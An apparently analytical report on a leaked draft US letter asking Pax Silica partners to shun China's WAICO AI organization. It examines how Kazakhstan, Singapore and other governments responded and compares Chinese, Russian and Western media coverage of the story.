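The declaration seeks to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials, manufacturing capabilities and knowledge whose theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by hostile actors could bring a military or intelligence advantage, create undue economic leverage or endanger national security. Critical infrastructure covers ports, transport and communications networks, energy grids and the digital platforms that coordinate them. For infrastructure, the signatories worry about disruption, hostile control and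 the exposure of data. They also want stronger enforcement of each country's own rules on both categories.

Five proposed working groups would turn the declaration into practical cooperation on pro-innovation policy, the adoption of AI across the economy, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. The State Department said the coalition now had "a common baseline and a path to act on it", but Bureaucracy Times noted that the declaration leaves open how the governments will carry out their commitments.

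Neither outlet reports that the declaration has a clause about joining other organizations. It very probably has none, because Singapore signed while it was considering WAICO's invitation, and that would have made such a clause newsworthy.

The San Francisco text supports the exclusivity demand somewhat better than the earlier texts did, because WAICO promotes joint research and the San Francisco signatories count knowledge as a sensitive technology. If Singapore joined WAICO, it would have to keep some research projects away from Chinese partners, and American officials could point to a text it had signed. But each government would still enforce its own rules.

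The smaller group would also fit the distinction Helberg drew in January between minerals and more sensitive work, because its ten members could keep the sensitive work among themselves without expelling a dual member.

Science and Technology Daily predicted that excluding China would raise costs and cause the signatories' companies to lose markets. Apart from its hostile tone, this argument resembles the administration's own reasons for selling chips to China.

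### Rival offices or one strategy

One explanation for the mismatch is that different offices were pursuing different goals. The State Department manages relations with partner countries, while the Commerce Department decides on export licenses and hears from the companies that want them. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the licensing bureau, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals for China, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

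Poor coordination would also explain the events of June. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which lets developers give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. The order is voluntary and expressly rules out mandatory licensing, Tanner and colleagues write. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force two models offline worldwide. Less than two weeks after that, the State Department hosted the governments it wanted to buy American AI. Daniel Remler, a former State Department technology adviser, told the panel covered by Axios that the industry was "kind of frozen in place". Congress seems to have been confused as well. The five senators had to ask which agencies were responsible, and Senate appropriators called for a State Department strategy covering Pax Silica and foreign AI technologies, according to Bureaucracy Times.

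The other explanation is that the administration was mixing pressure and offers on purpose. *Pax Silica*, an analysis from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, treats the coalition and the H200 decision as parts of one approach. On this account, Washington no longer thinks it must slow its competitors down. It wants to stay ahead with the most advanced chips, sell in more markets to pay for that lead, and ally itself with the countries that control bottlenecks in the supply chain. Selling China a chip that is good but not the best fits this approach, and so does Helberg's defense of the sales. An exclusivity demand could fit too, as a way to tie the bottleneck countries closer while giving up little. But Washington would lose more if the demand drove out Kazakhstan, which it wanted in the coalition for its minerals.

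The chip sales were more likely deliberate than not. They followed an administration plan, they brought in revenue, and the head of Pax Silica defended them in public. The treatment of partners looks improvised, because a government trying to bind other countries to American technology would not plan to cut them off from it just before a summit, or to put a founding member on a license list the day after that country signed a security declaration.

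Events may have influenced the timing of even the November rule. The Wall Street Journal called it "long-awaited", so officials had been working on it for some time, but the newspaper also saw the influence of a scandal at Nvidia. Inquisitr reported that the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier after acknowledging an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center business that buys from Nvidia. Meanwhile, EconoTimes reported that lawmakers were asking whether officials had mishandled an investigation into chip diversion.

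Policy may also simply have hardened during the year. The known licenses for China date from December to May, the draft letter surfaced in August, and the chip rule and the San Francisco Declaration came in November. If so, the letter was an early sign of a tougher line. But by November American officials were writing rules on chips, data and ports and still had not published one about membership in other organizations, which weakens this explanation.

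## How Kazakhstan, Singapore and other governments responded

Only two of the governments on the letter's mailing list are known to have had a real choice between Pax Silica and WAICO. Kazakhstan had signed both texts before the leak. China had invited Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, to take part in WAICO. By early December 2026 there was no sign that Kazakhstan had left either coalition, and Singapore had announced no decision. Most of the other governments on the list had shown no interest in joining WAICO, so their staying out is poor evidence that the exclusivity demand had any effect.

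### What Kazakhstan wants from each side

Oil makes up about half of Kazakhstan's exports, and its governments have promised for decades to reduce that share. AI is the latest plan for doing so. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev set up a council on AI in May 2025, and that September the country created an AI ministry under a deputy prime minister. According to RUSI, officials want AI to improve how the state and the economy run and to become an export industry. Kazakhstan does not make the core technology, so both aims depend on foreign suppliers.

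American companies supply the parts of Kazakhstan's AI sector that would be hardest to replace. Both national supercomputers run on Nvidia's H200 chips. In June 2026 the AI ministry and the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data center developer that works with Nvidia, for a site in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz. The AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, says the site will have 100,000 AI chips, including some of Nvidia's newest, with a planned investment of $10 billion. Developers built the two main Kazakh-language models on models published by Meta. Google has agreed to run part of its cloud network from Astana.

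Little of this depends on Pax Silica. Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export license before it could start its first supercomputer, but that delay dates from late 2024, a year before the coalition existed. Astana mainly hoped that joining would draw investors' attention. *Kazakhstan’s Pax Silica Accession Bodes Well for Foreign Investment* (Alimzhanov, 2026) called the accession "an investment signal". *Kazakhstan Joins Pax Silica and AI Opportunity Partnership* (Newsfile, 2026), a press release issued from Washington three days after the signing, promoted it in much the same way.

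Haidar (2026) reports in *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* that Astana also hosted talks on critical minerals that month between the United States and all five Central Asian states, and that the American side spoke openly about wanting the region in its supply chains.

Joining WAICO gave Kazakhstan a seat in an organization where governments would discuss rules for AI, and it gave Tokayev an opportunity to do Beijing a favor. Equipment was less of a reason, since Kazakhstan does not need to be a member to trade with China, its neighbor and one of its leading trading partners. Haidar notes that China offers countries without advanced technology of their own broader access to Chinese systems. Chinese companies already supply parts of several layers of Kazakhstan's AI stack, though RUSI found the full extent harder to establish than the American share.

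Tokayev spoke on 17 July, the day after the signing, at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and began his speech in Mandarin. "No country should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence," he said, arguing that every state should have the chance to build its own digital infrastructure and institutions. He stood at Xi Jinping's right for the group photograph and spoke second, ahead of two prime ministers and the UN Secretary-General. RUSI points out that hosts settle such arrangements in advance, so they are decent evidence of how much China valued Kazakhstan's presence. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) also listed Kazakhstan first among the founders it named.

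The speech fitted awkwardly with Kazakhstan's other new membership, because Helberg had criticized digital sovereignty weeks earlier. But Tokayev was asking for foreign help, including from American firms, to build his country's infrastructure.

Both signatures follow from what Kazakh officials call a multi-vector foreign policy, which means keeping useful relations with several powers and depending on none of them. The official foreign-policy concept refers to mutually beneficial ties with any state or organization of practical interest to Kazakhstan, according to The Times of Central Asia. As a large, landlocked country between Russia and China, Kazakhstan has obvious reasons for such a policy. It signed on to WAICO four weeks before anyone outside Washington is known to have heard of the American demand, so it did not join to defy that demand.

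### Kazakhstan after the leak

Kazakhstan is not known to have replied in public. Its silence is understandable, because defending the WAICO signature would have started a dispute over a letter that Washington might never send, and promising to reconsider it would have embarrassed Tokayev a few weeks after he had stood beside Xi.

American officials may have raised the matter in private. According to a second-hand account, they did so during Assistant Secretary Paul Kapur's August visit to Astana. If that is right, the weeks that followed were the best natural test of the demand so far, because Kazakhstan, the only government that had joined both coalitions, had heard the objection directly.

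Kazakhstan continued to do business with American companies. On 2 October, Kazakhtelecom, Firebird's Kazakh arm and a third company signed an initial agreement to build a data center. Construction at Ekibastuz was under way, and Madiyev said he planned to commission 186 megawatts of capacity in 2027. This is the strongest available evidence that Kazakhstan had not yet lost anything it cared about by belonging to both coalitions.

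The initial agreement signed in October is still limited evidence of what the Commerce Department will decide. Firebird is a private developer with its own reasons to keep a customer, and the agreement could fall through. The chips will presumably need an export license, as the H200s did, and the department can refuse one at any point before delivery.

The two memberships had not changed by late October, according to RUSI. Kazakhstan is not known to have ratified the WAICO agreement, but few signatories had done so by early December, so this is weak evidence of a concession to Washington.

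### Whether Kazakhstan can keep both

The best argument that Kazakhstan can belong to both Pax Silica and WAICO is based on what the memberships involve. The Times of Central Asia accepts that Washington's concern is understandable, since Pax Silica is supposed to protect sensitive technology. It then asks what Kazakhstan has agreed to do through WAICO, how it will carry that out, and whether any of it affects a specific Pax Silica project. The published terms commit Kazakhstan to very little, so an American official who wanted it out of WAICO would have to argue from what the organization might become.

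The Astana Times' *Experts* (2026) makes the more ambitious argument that AI could change how countries group themselves. On this view, governments will come to value compatible systems and trustworthy partners as much as membership in a bloc. That outcome would suit Kazakhstan very well, which is a reason to treat the argument with caution. Events in the following months point the other way, since in November the United States signed a new security text with nine partners and extended its chip licensing to five more countries.

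The same article sets out the opposing argument, that as a technology becomes more strategically important, great powers look for partners they can trust and become less comfortable with those that keep deep ties to a rival. Kazakhstan's own plans add to that discomfort. American officials are unlikely to worry much about a country with one small supercomputer, but if it has 100,000 advanced chips and a close relationship with Beijing, they will want to know who can use those chips.

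Zamir Karazhanov, a Kazakh political scientist whom Haidar quotes, thinks his country is unlikely to give up cooperation with China on AI, though he says much depends on how far Washington will go and whether it makes technological alignment a condition of partnership. His prediction is probably right, but it doesn't settle whether Kazakhstan will stay in WAICO. Kazakhstan could leave the organization and still buy Chinese equipment, use Chinese open-weight models and send students to Shanghai, although Beijing would be offended and Tokayev would lose face.

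Kazakhstan's choice depends mainly on what Washington threatens. If it were excluded from Pax Silica, the penalty Reuters described, Kazakhstan would lose a planned minerals zone and some prestige with investors. Refusal of a chip license could stop the Ekibastuz project, and Chinese suppliers would struggle to replace Nvidia's newest chips in the quantity it needs. If American officials tied the license to WAICO membership, Kazakhstan would probably freeze or drop the membership, because it gets little from the organization that it could not get directly from China.

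The United States has good reasons not to force Kazakhstan to choose. It wants Kazakhstan's minerals and wants American companies to build the data centers there. It can address its main security concern by making the license require that no Chinese company rent the chips or work inside the data centers. Kazakhstan is therefore more likely to stay in both organizations, despite the American demand for exclusivity, and accept restrictions project by project.

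### Singapore's answer to parliament

Singapore treated Pax Silica as a modest commitment from the beginning. Its Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) sent a senior civil servant, Chng Kai Fong, to the founding summit in December 2025, and soon called the Declaration non-binding. In January Louis Chua, a member of parliament, asked what Singapore was contributing, which of its companies were taking part, and how the government would measure success. MDDI (2026) began its answer by saying that taking part was in keeping with Singapore's usual approach of working with partners "on the basis of mutual benefit".

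Chua filed another question in September, after the leak. His colleague Neo Kok Beng also filed one, asking about Singapore's "strategic option and positioning" between the two coalitions. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, answered both on 9 September and confirmed that the government was considering China's invitation.

In the rest of her answer, which MDDI published in full, Teo said Singapore works with other countries through many platforms, which "arise at different times, serve different purposes, and evolve". She cited Singapore's Cyber Dialogue with the United States, its Digital Policy Dialogue with China, and her own seat on a UN-linked AI commission that has members from both countries. She said it was "less meaningful" to compare individual initiatives one to one, and that what mattered was Singapore's overall relationship with each partner.

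Teo did not mention the letter, but her remarks are hard to read as anything but polite disagreement with its premise. Calling WAICO "duplicative" requires the one-to-one comparison she declined to make. If platforms serve different purposes, joining one does not rule out joining another.

She also left Singapore room to refuse. She said it would judge any initiative by its objectives, by the areas of common interest and by "how it complements our existing engagements", which include Pax Silica. Singapore could therefore turn down the Chinese invitation by saying that WAICO did not complement Pax Silica, without admitting to American pressure.

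Teo was also concerned that AI systems and rules should work together across borders, because conflicting standards would cause problems for Singaporean companies, according to SUN MEDIA's *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026) ("Singapore considers joining China-led AI organization; experts fear US technology sanctions in retaliation"), a Taiwanese digest of foreign reports. The point does not appear in her published answer, so she may have made it in a follow-up exchange. The digest is not fully reliable, since it says the American letter was meant for "more than ten" countries, while Reuters reported 35.

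The concern is still plausible, because Singapore soon raised it elsewhere. Later in September, Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan called at the United Nations for common rules, shared testing standards and possibly a new international institution to manage the risks of AI, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). WAICO was ten weeks old by then, and Singapore would have had less reason to suggest another institution if it saw WAICO as the natural place to agree on common rules. This is weak evidence that Singapore was not in a hurry to join, since a country can want both a UN body and WAICO membership.

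A concern about standards can support either decision. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said on 17 July that China wanted closer coordination on AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, The Astana Times reports. If WAICO takes up that work, Singapore might prefer to help write the standards, but it might also fear ending up with one set of rules for Chinese customers and another for American ones.

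### What Singapore risked by joining

The analysts in the SUN MEDIA digest saw benefits in joining WAICO. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, said membership could give Singapore a greater say over standards for governing AI, provided the organization does substantial work and operates independently. WAICO's voting rules and budget were still unpublished, so Singapore had no good way to check whether the organization would meet those conditions. Miguel Alberto Gomez of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy said membership would give Singapore technology it cannot develop alone and make it less dependent on the United States and its partners.

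However, the digest reports that unnamed analysts warned joining could bring American technology sanctions. Sanctions seem unlikely, because Singapore is a major customer of American technology and a founder of the coalition Washington was trying to build up, and the draft letter threatened only exclusion from Pax Silica. More plausibly, American officials could take longer over export licenses, attach stricter conditions or leave Singapore out of sensitive projects. The analysts also thought membership might limit Singapore's dealings with countries that lean toward the American camp. Gomez said the situation was not new for Singapore, which has to put its own strategic interests first and stay on good terms with both powers.

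In November, the Commerce Department's new licensing rule covered Singapore even though it had signed the San Francisco Declaration. This imposed part of the feared penalty for joining WAICO on a country that had not joined. Singaporean officials could conclude that loyalty had not protected them, which makes avoiding WAICO for Washington's sake look less worthwhile. Or they could conclude that this was a bad time to annoy American officials, who were now deciding on each large order of chips. The second consideration is probably stronger, because Singaporean companies want those chips soon.

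According to SUN MEDIA, seven of ASEAN's eleven members had already joined WAICO: Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar at its founding, and Brunei and Vietnam at the end of July. Joining would therefore not make Singapore an outlier in its region. If SUN MEDIA is right that Malaysia was a founder, then three of the five countries on the November license list were WAICO founders. But the other two, Singapore and Thailand, were not, so the five countries' data centers remain a likelier explanation for the list than WAICO membership.

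As of early December, there was no official announcement that Singapore had accepted or declined. Delay was reasonable because the State Department was not known to have sent the letter and WAICO had probably not begun work. Singapore was also losing little by waiting, since governments that signed weeks after the July ceremony still counted as founders. The delay does not show that the letter worked, because Singapore had already not signed at the July 2026 ceremony, a year after China first proposed the organization and before the public knew of any American objection.

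### The Gulf, India and the Philippines

Several other members of Pax Silica do enough business with China, or are independent enough of Washington, that the demand could have mattered to them. None of them is known to have joined WAICO. After the leak, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and India moved closer to Washington by signing the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes the declaration as an effort against the unauthorized transfer and misuse of technology.

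The declaration expresses political cooperation, and Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that it imposes no automatic trade bans or treaty-like duties. A country could sign it and still keep most of its Chinese business, and Singapore signed while it was considering China's invitation. The signatures show that the leak had not driven partners away from Washington, but they are not evidence that any country had accepted exclusivity.

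The UAE also has a separate channel to Washington through its AI partnership with the United States, which has its own working group. Asked about the partnership at the June summit, Helberg said that "in light of current events" its work was "even more meaningful", The National reported. He also praised the country's courage in what he called an "incredibly trying time". Given these remarks, he is unlikely to expel the UAE for belonging to a rival initiative, and Emirati officials could reasonably assume that a rule on such memberships would apply to them loosely, if at all.

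India joined Pax Silica in New Delhi on 20 February, nearly six months before the leak and before WAICO existed. Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) presents the move as a sign that India and the United States were resetting their ties after a turbulent year. India's reasons therefore had to do with that relationship. India has no fixed objection to joining organizations that include China, since it belongs to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, among others. But its border dispute and long rivalry with China are enough to explain why it would stay out of an organization based in Shanghai, regardless of the US letter.

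The Philippines was even less likely to join WAICO, because it is an American treaty ally and has clashed with Chinese ships in the South China Sea for years. Its disputes over Pax Silica were domestic ones about land and jurisdiction. Tens of thousands of people protested in November against the planned industrial hub, according to Focal News' *US and Nine Allies Sign AI Supply-Chain Pact in San Francisco* (2026). If the Philippine government ever leaves the coalition, those protests are a more plausible cause than the exclusivity demand.

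### Lithuania, and the pause in new signatures

Lithuania is the closest example of the effect Washington might have hoped for. It signed the AI Opportunity Statement in June, as LRT's *Lietuva prisijungė prie JAV iniciatyvos stiprinti bendradarbiavimą DI srityje* (2026) ("Lithuania joined a US initiative to strengthen cooperation on AI") reports, but was not a member of Pax Silica. For governments in that position, the letter would have set out the terms for joining. On 19 September, five weeks after the leak, Foreign Minister Kęstutis Budrys said that Lithuania planned to sign the Declaration.

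Budrys made the remark in Washington, where he met David Copley, who handles global supply chains at the US National Security Council. Daily Baltic's *Budrys* (2026) quotes him saying that Lithuania seeks to be "a trusted US partner". He wanted "like-minded" countries to cooperate along the whole chain from raw materials to AI, and to invest together in research and industry. By early December, there was no report that Lithuania had signed the *Pax Silica Declaration*. A government website carries the text without signatures, which shows only that officials in Vilnius had a copy.

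Lithuania was hardly undecided between Washington and Beijing, so the timing alone doesn't show that the US demand swayed it. Its relations with China collapsed in 2021, after it let Taiwan open a representative office in Vilnius under its own name and Beijing responded by blocking Lithuanian trade. Lithuania would have had almost nothing to lose by choosing Pax Silica over WAICO. Budrys also talked about critical minerals, semiconductors and defense, which are ordinary reasons for a small state near Russia to want closer ties with the United States.

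Both coalitions stopped growing. EconoTimes counted no more WAICO signatories on 10 November than there had been in mid-August. ITIF counted 25 Pax Silica signatories on the eve of the leak, and RUSI gave the same number on 22 October.

Nine governments joined WAICO in about a month, but none is known to have joined in the almost three months after Reuters published its story. The letter probably did not cause this pause, because WAICO's earlier recruits had come overwhelmingly from outside the letter's intended recipients. Togo, Sudan and Iran had no place in Pax Silica to lose, so an American threat of exclusion could not have deterred other governments in their position. Most likely, the governments that were keen on WAICO signed around the July ceremony, and the others were waiting to see whether the organization would do anything.

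The pause in Pax Silica has a similar explanation. Governments had tended to join around summits and official visits, and there was no general summit in the fall. The leak could have made some candidates hesitate, because joining now appeared to carry a condition that it had not in June, but no government is known to have given that reason. Bangladesh, which received an American invitation two weeks before the leak, is not among the known members, but it may simply have been taking its time.

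### What an effect would look like

If the demand had changed what governments do, one would expect at least some of these developments after 14 August: Kazakhstan would leave WAICO or announce that it was suspending participation; a government on the mailing list that had been considering WAICO would turn it down; addressees outside Pax Silica would join it faster than before and promise to stay out of Chinese initiatives. If countries that were not on the list also slowed equally in joining WAICO, the letter could not be the cause.

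| Government | Position at the time of the leak | Known moves by early December 2026 | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Had signed both texts | No known withdrawal from either; no known ratification of WAICO | None in public |
| Singapore | In Pax Silica, not in WAICO | Considering China's invitation; signed the San Francisco Declaration | Unclear |
| Lithuania | Had signed only the AI Opportunity Statement | Said it planned to join Pax Silica; no known signature | Weak |
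| UAE, Qatar and India | In Pax Silica, not known to be in WAICO | Signed the San Francisco Declaration | Very weak |
| Philippines | In Pax Silica, not known to be in WAICO | Protests against the industrial hub | None |

No government is known to have left either coalition, or to have refused one because of the other. Singapore's delay and Lithuania's announcement somewhat favor Washington, but both have ordinary explanations and can be explained without the letter.

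The absence of an effect is only weak evidence that the demand doesn't work, though. Only two governments, Kazakhstan and Singapore, clearly had something to decide, and most of the signatures on both sides predate the leak. As far as anyone knows, the 35 governments never received the letter and only read about it in the news, which reported that officials might change it. Because Washington has not made the threat officially, governments have a good reason to wait, and Kazakhstan and Singapore appear to have done so.

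Governments also have good reason to keep such decisions private. If an American ambassador had persuaded a minister to ignore an invitation from Beijing, neither side would want to announce it, and to outsiders the country would seem never to have been interested. A government could also have told Washington privately that it would not accept the rule, and the department could then have set the draft aside. Kapur's reported visit to Astana is the only sign of such a conversation, and Kazakhstan's answer is unknown. The other addressees' silence is also weak evidence, because Kazakhstan's embassy is the only one among the addressees that Reuters is known to have contacted.

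Ratifying the WAICO agreement would be the clearest signal so far of Kazakhstan's position. If it ratifies, and especially if it hosts the organization's first meeting as Tokayev has offered, it will have chosen to keep both memberships knowing that the United States objects. If most of the other founders ratify during 2027 and Kazakhstan does not, the US demand will probably have had some effect, even if neither government ever mentions it.

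## How Chinese, Russian and Western media presented the letter

The US government published nothing about the letter, so most people, probably including many officials in the 35 governments, learned of it from the news. Chinese newspapers accused the United States of splitting the world in two, while most Russian outlets relayed the Reuters story with a stronger verb in the headline. The outlet that used the phrase "AI cold war" in a headline was a European technology site, not a Chinese or Russian one.

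### The sample

The comparison covers 25 dated items from 15 to 19 August 2026: 12 Chinese, six Russian and seven from elsewhere. They come from eight searches of one news collection (five in English, two in Russian and one in Chinese), with copies of the same article counted once. None of the searches specifically targeted the weeks after 19 August, so the sample shows the first reaction but not how coverage developed by mid-September. It includes nothing from the Russian state outlets TASS and RT, and only one item, in Korean, from CGTN. These gaps don't show that any of these outlets ignored the story.

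The 25 items appear to derive from one Reuters story, and none of the other outlets reports having seen the draft. Eight of the 12 Chinese items report the same answer from a government press briefing. Three of the other four come from Global Times, a nationalist newspaper under the Communist Party's People's Daily.

### Beijing's official answer

On 19 August, The Paper, a state-owned news site in Shanghai, asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian about the letter. Lin said that all countries have the right to decide whom to partner with, and that China "firmly opposes forcing countries to take sides or creating bloc confrontation on AI". He asked all sides to drop the "zero-sum mentality" and to respect digital sovereignty, an idea Helberg had attacked in June. The ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on August 19, 2026* (2026) has the full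 exchange.

Lin's answer was mild. The Paper had asked about the US government, but he did not name the United States, Pax Silica or WAICO, and he made no threats. He may have kept his tone down because the US and China were reportedly due to hold talks on AI in September, according to press reports relayed in July by RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency. Lin may also have spoken about the letter on other days. The Russian government may well have commented too, since the sample has no comment from it but the searches did not look for any.

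Chinese state media then spread Lin's answer in several languages, with some differences in wording. The ministry's English transcript has "bloc confrontation", while Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026) translates the same Chinese words as "camp-based confrontation". Xinhua's Russian service used "bloc". A count of the word "bloc" in Chinese coverage would therefore partly reflect translators' choices.

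Xinhua also simplified the rule in the draft letter. Reuters quoted the draft as ruling out initiatives that both duplicate Pax Silica and conflict with it. Xinhua's English report mentioned only the duplication, and its Chinese report only the conflict, so each described a broader rule than the one in the draft. The state broadcaster CCTV described the question only as being about a "co-signing" request, which did not tell its audience what Washington wanted.

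Xinhua's short Chinese dispatch says the United States plans to write to the signatories, but a repost on the Sina portal says it "has already written" to them. The two phrases differ by one Chinese character, which the reposter may have mistyped or copied from an early version that Xinhua then corrected. Zhi News, another Chinese outlet, also left out the plan in its headline, which says Washington is writing to 35 countries, but the summary below says "plans to". Neither is good evidence that the State Department sent anything, because the ministry's transcript and the versions on Xinhua's own sites all describe a plan.

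### Chinese newspapers

The newspapers had reacted before the ministry, and much more angrily. China Daily's *Washington should stop creating division by coercing other nations to take sides* (2026), a 16 August editorial, accused Washington of trying to "engineer confrontation" and called its approach "hegemonic". The editorial mentioned that the letter was a draft. But where Reuters had written, without attribution, that the United States "hopes to starve China of resources", the editorial said Washington "obviously hopes" to do so.

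The same day, Qi and Yin (2026) reported the story for Global Times in *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble*. They cited both the draft and the unnamed official, and kept Reuters' caveat that officials might still amend the text. Their changes were in the background paragraphs, where Martina had described Pax Silica as "aimed at securing supply chains" and they described it as focused on "consolidating Western dominance" over them.

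Qi and Yin also left Kazakhstan out of the list of members. They named only Japan, South Korea and Australia and credited the list to Reuters, although Martina had named Kazakhstan first and pointed out that it belonged to both coalitions. The Chinese-language Global Times left it out as well. The omission is a little odd, because a country that had joined both coalitions was the best available proof that nobody needed to choose. The editors may not have wanted to draw attention to a WAICO founder that had also signed up with Washington, or they may have preferred members that their readers would recognize as American allies.

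Most of the argument in these reports comes from Chinese experts. Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies told Qi and Yin that Washington was "drawing a digital curtain to split the global market in two". The reporters added that American companies were suffering too. Apple was testing Chinese memory chips during a shortage, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration did not want the company to buy them. Their article ended with China's alternative, which includes 5,000 places in AI training and seminars for developing countries over five years.

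The Chinese-language Global Times used the phrase "tech bullying" in its headline. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese commerce ministry's academy, told the paper that Pax Silica was the hard core of the American system and the AI Opportunity Statement was its "soft" extension. Hu Qimu, from a forum on the digital economy, expected an American blockade to push China to build AI that relies less on Western technology.

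Global Times' *Washington's AI split strategy is already dead on arrival* (2026), an opinion piece of 17 August, took Hu's argument furthest. It never uses the words "draft" or "letter" and treats the demand as settled policy. It argues that no country can do without either China's market or America's computing power, so governments will weaken the rule, get around it or obey it "only in words". It also warns that the rule will raise costs and split markets, but a policy that everyone evades is unlikely to do that much damage, though it might do some before it failed. The piece defends a single global AI network and blames Washington for splitting it, yet looks forward to an "independent technology ecosystem" led by China, which would create the same split.

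### Russian outlets

The Russian items contain much less argument. RIA Novosti's *Вашингтон потребует от стран выбрать между США и КНР в сфере ИИ* (2026) ("Washington will demand that countries choose between the US and China in AI") appeared shortly after 1 a.m. Moscow time on 15 August. It is one of the most careful reports in the sample. RIA cited the draft and the American official, quoted the key sentence, and noted that Reuters could not establish when Washington would send the letter or whether officials would change it.

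RIA did not mention Kazakhstan, Russia's neighbor and ally, or WAICO, the Chinese organization that Russia had helped found four weeks earlier. The story was an easy opportunity to promote WAICO, had Russian state media wanted to.

Other Russian outlets were less restrained. Life.ru, a site that receives money from Russia's digital ministry, published *США хотят заставить 35 стран выбирать между собой и Китаем* (2026) ("The US wants to force 35 countries to choose between itself and China") and illustrated it with a picture made in ChatGPT. The weekly Argumenty Nedeli (2026) wrote in its headline that the United States "demands" a choice, but in its summary that the United States was only preparing to ask for one.

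Two technology sites focused more on the contest itself. The pseudonymous Darth Sahara (2026) put Kazakhstan in the headline of *США требуют от 35 стран выбрать между американским и китайским альянсами* ("The US demands that 35 countries choose between the American and Chinese alliances") as the only country to have chosen both. Antipov (2026) summed up the choice in *35 стран получат письмо из Госдепа с ультиматумом* ("35 countries will receive a State Department letter with an ultimatum") as one between Beijing's open models and Washington's "closed club". No other Russian item comes as close to making China's case in its own words.

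Sputnik's Chinese service sounds like the Chinese press because it copied from it. Its 19 August headline is almost word for word the one The Paper had published 25 minutes earlier, so it is not evidence of a Russian view of the letter.

Chinese newspapers were defending an organization and answering an accusation, and they wrote about fairness and the harm to global AI. Russia was not among the 35 governments and had little at stake. Its outlets treated the story as a quarrel between two bigger powers, with Kazakhstan as the local angle.

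### Coverage elsewhere

The Ukrainian agency UNN used the same kind of forceful verb as Russian media, writing that the United States "demands" that countries pick a side. The most exact headline in the sample is *Draft US Letter Tells 35 Partners to Pick an AI Coalition* (Diarra, 2026), published by The Rio Times in Brazil, a WAICO founder. The article's summary calls the letter "unsent".

Other rewrites omitted one of the two sources. China Economic Review's *US to tell partners to pick side in AI race* (2026) attributes the opening claim only to "a leaked internal memo", which implies that the threat of exclusion was in the document, although it may have come from the official.

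The table lists 14 of the 25 items. The third column shows whether the headline or opening passage blames anyone for dividing the world, and the fourth shows whether those same lines mention a draft and the unnamed official.

| Outlet or author, August 2026 | Headline, in English | Blamed for the division | Draft / official | Charged words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chinese** | | | | |
| China Daily, 16th | Washington should stop creating division | United States | Yes / no | take sides, bloc, hegemonic, zero-sum |
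| Qi and Yin, 16th | US AI take-sides push risks tech split | United States | Yes / yes | take sides, zero-sum |
| Global Times in Chinese, 17th | US reportedly wants to force countries to "choose one of two" | United States | Yes / yes | take sides, bullying |
| Global Times opinion, 17th | Washington's AI split strategy is already dead on arrival | United States | No / no | iron curtain, hegemon, zero-sum |
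| Xinhua in English, 19th | China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI | United States, by implication | No / no | taking sides, camp-based, zero-sum |
| **Russian** | | | | |
| RIA Novosti, 15th | Washington will demand that countries choose | Nobody | Yes / yes | None |
| Life.ru, 15th | The US wants to force 35 countries to choose | United States, by implication | Yes / yes | force |
| Darth Sahara, 16th | The US demands that 35 countries choose | Nobody | No / no | demands |
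| Antipov, 19th | 35 countries will receive a letter with an ultimatum | United States, by implication | No / no | ultimatum, closed club |
| Sputnik in Chinese, 19th | US requires all parties to "take sides" | United States, by implication | No / yes | take sides, camp confrontation |
| **Elsewhere** | | | | |
| UNN, 15th | The US demands that countries pick a side | Nobody | No / no | demands |
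| Martina, in The Manila Times, 16th | US to tell partners they must pick sides | Nobody | Yes / yes | pick sides |
| Diarra, 17th | Draft US letter tells 35 partners to pick an AI coalition | Nobody | Yes / no | None |
| The Next Web, 17th | US to make its allies pick a side in the AI cold war | Nobody | Yes / no | cold war, ultimatum |

"Take sides" is the most common phrase, but it is not a sign of Chinese influence, because the Reuters headline had already used "pick sides". "Zero-sum" is the word that distinguishes the Chinese items. "Hegemonic" and "hegemon" appear in the newspapers, but not in Lin's answer or the Russian items.

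### Who wrote about an "AI cold war"

The phrase "AI cold war" does not appear in the headlines or opening passages of the 18 Chinese and Russian items, and Lin did not use it either. This suggests that Chinese and Russian media did not frame the letter that way. The phrase's absence is mildly surprising, because Chinese officials have accused Washington of a "Cold War mentality" for years.

Only The Next Web used the phrase "cold war", in its headline of 17 August. Two days earlier, the same reporter had covered the story under a plainer headline about the United States telling 35 countries to pick a side. Nothing had happened in between to make the dispute more like a cold war, and the second headline was probably meant to attract more readers. The aggregator ChinaTechNews reprinted it the same day.

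Chinese writers borrowed Cold War imagery. Global Times wrote of a "political iron curtain", and Li Yong used the similar phrase "digital curtain". They used these images to accuse Washington of starting a division, whereas "AI cold war" describes a contest between two sides with China as an equal participant. Beijing presents WAICO as open to everyone, so it has good reason to avoid that phrase.

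The word "bloc" also spread from one side's coverage to the other's. Lin had used it only as a criticism, but ABC News' *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026), a wire story of 25 October from outside the sample, applied it to both groupings. Maps of two blocs also spread online in August, but using them to trace the idea would require knowing who drew them first.

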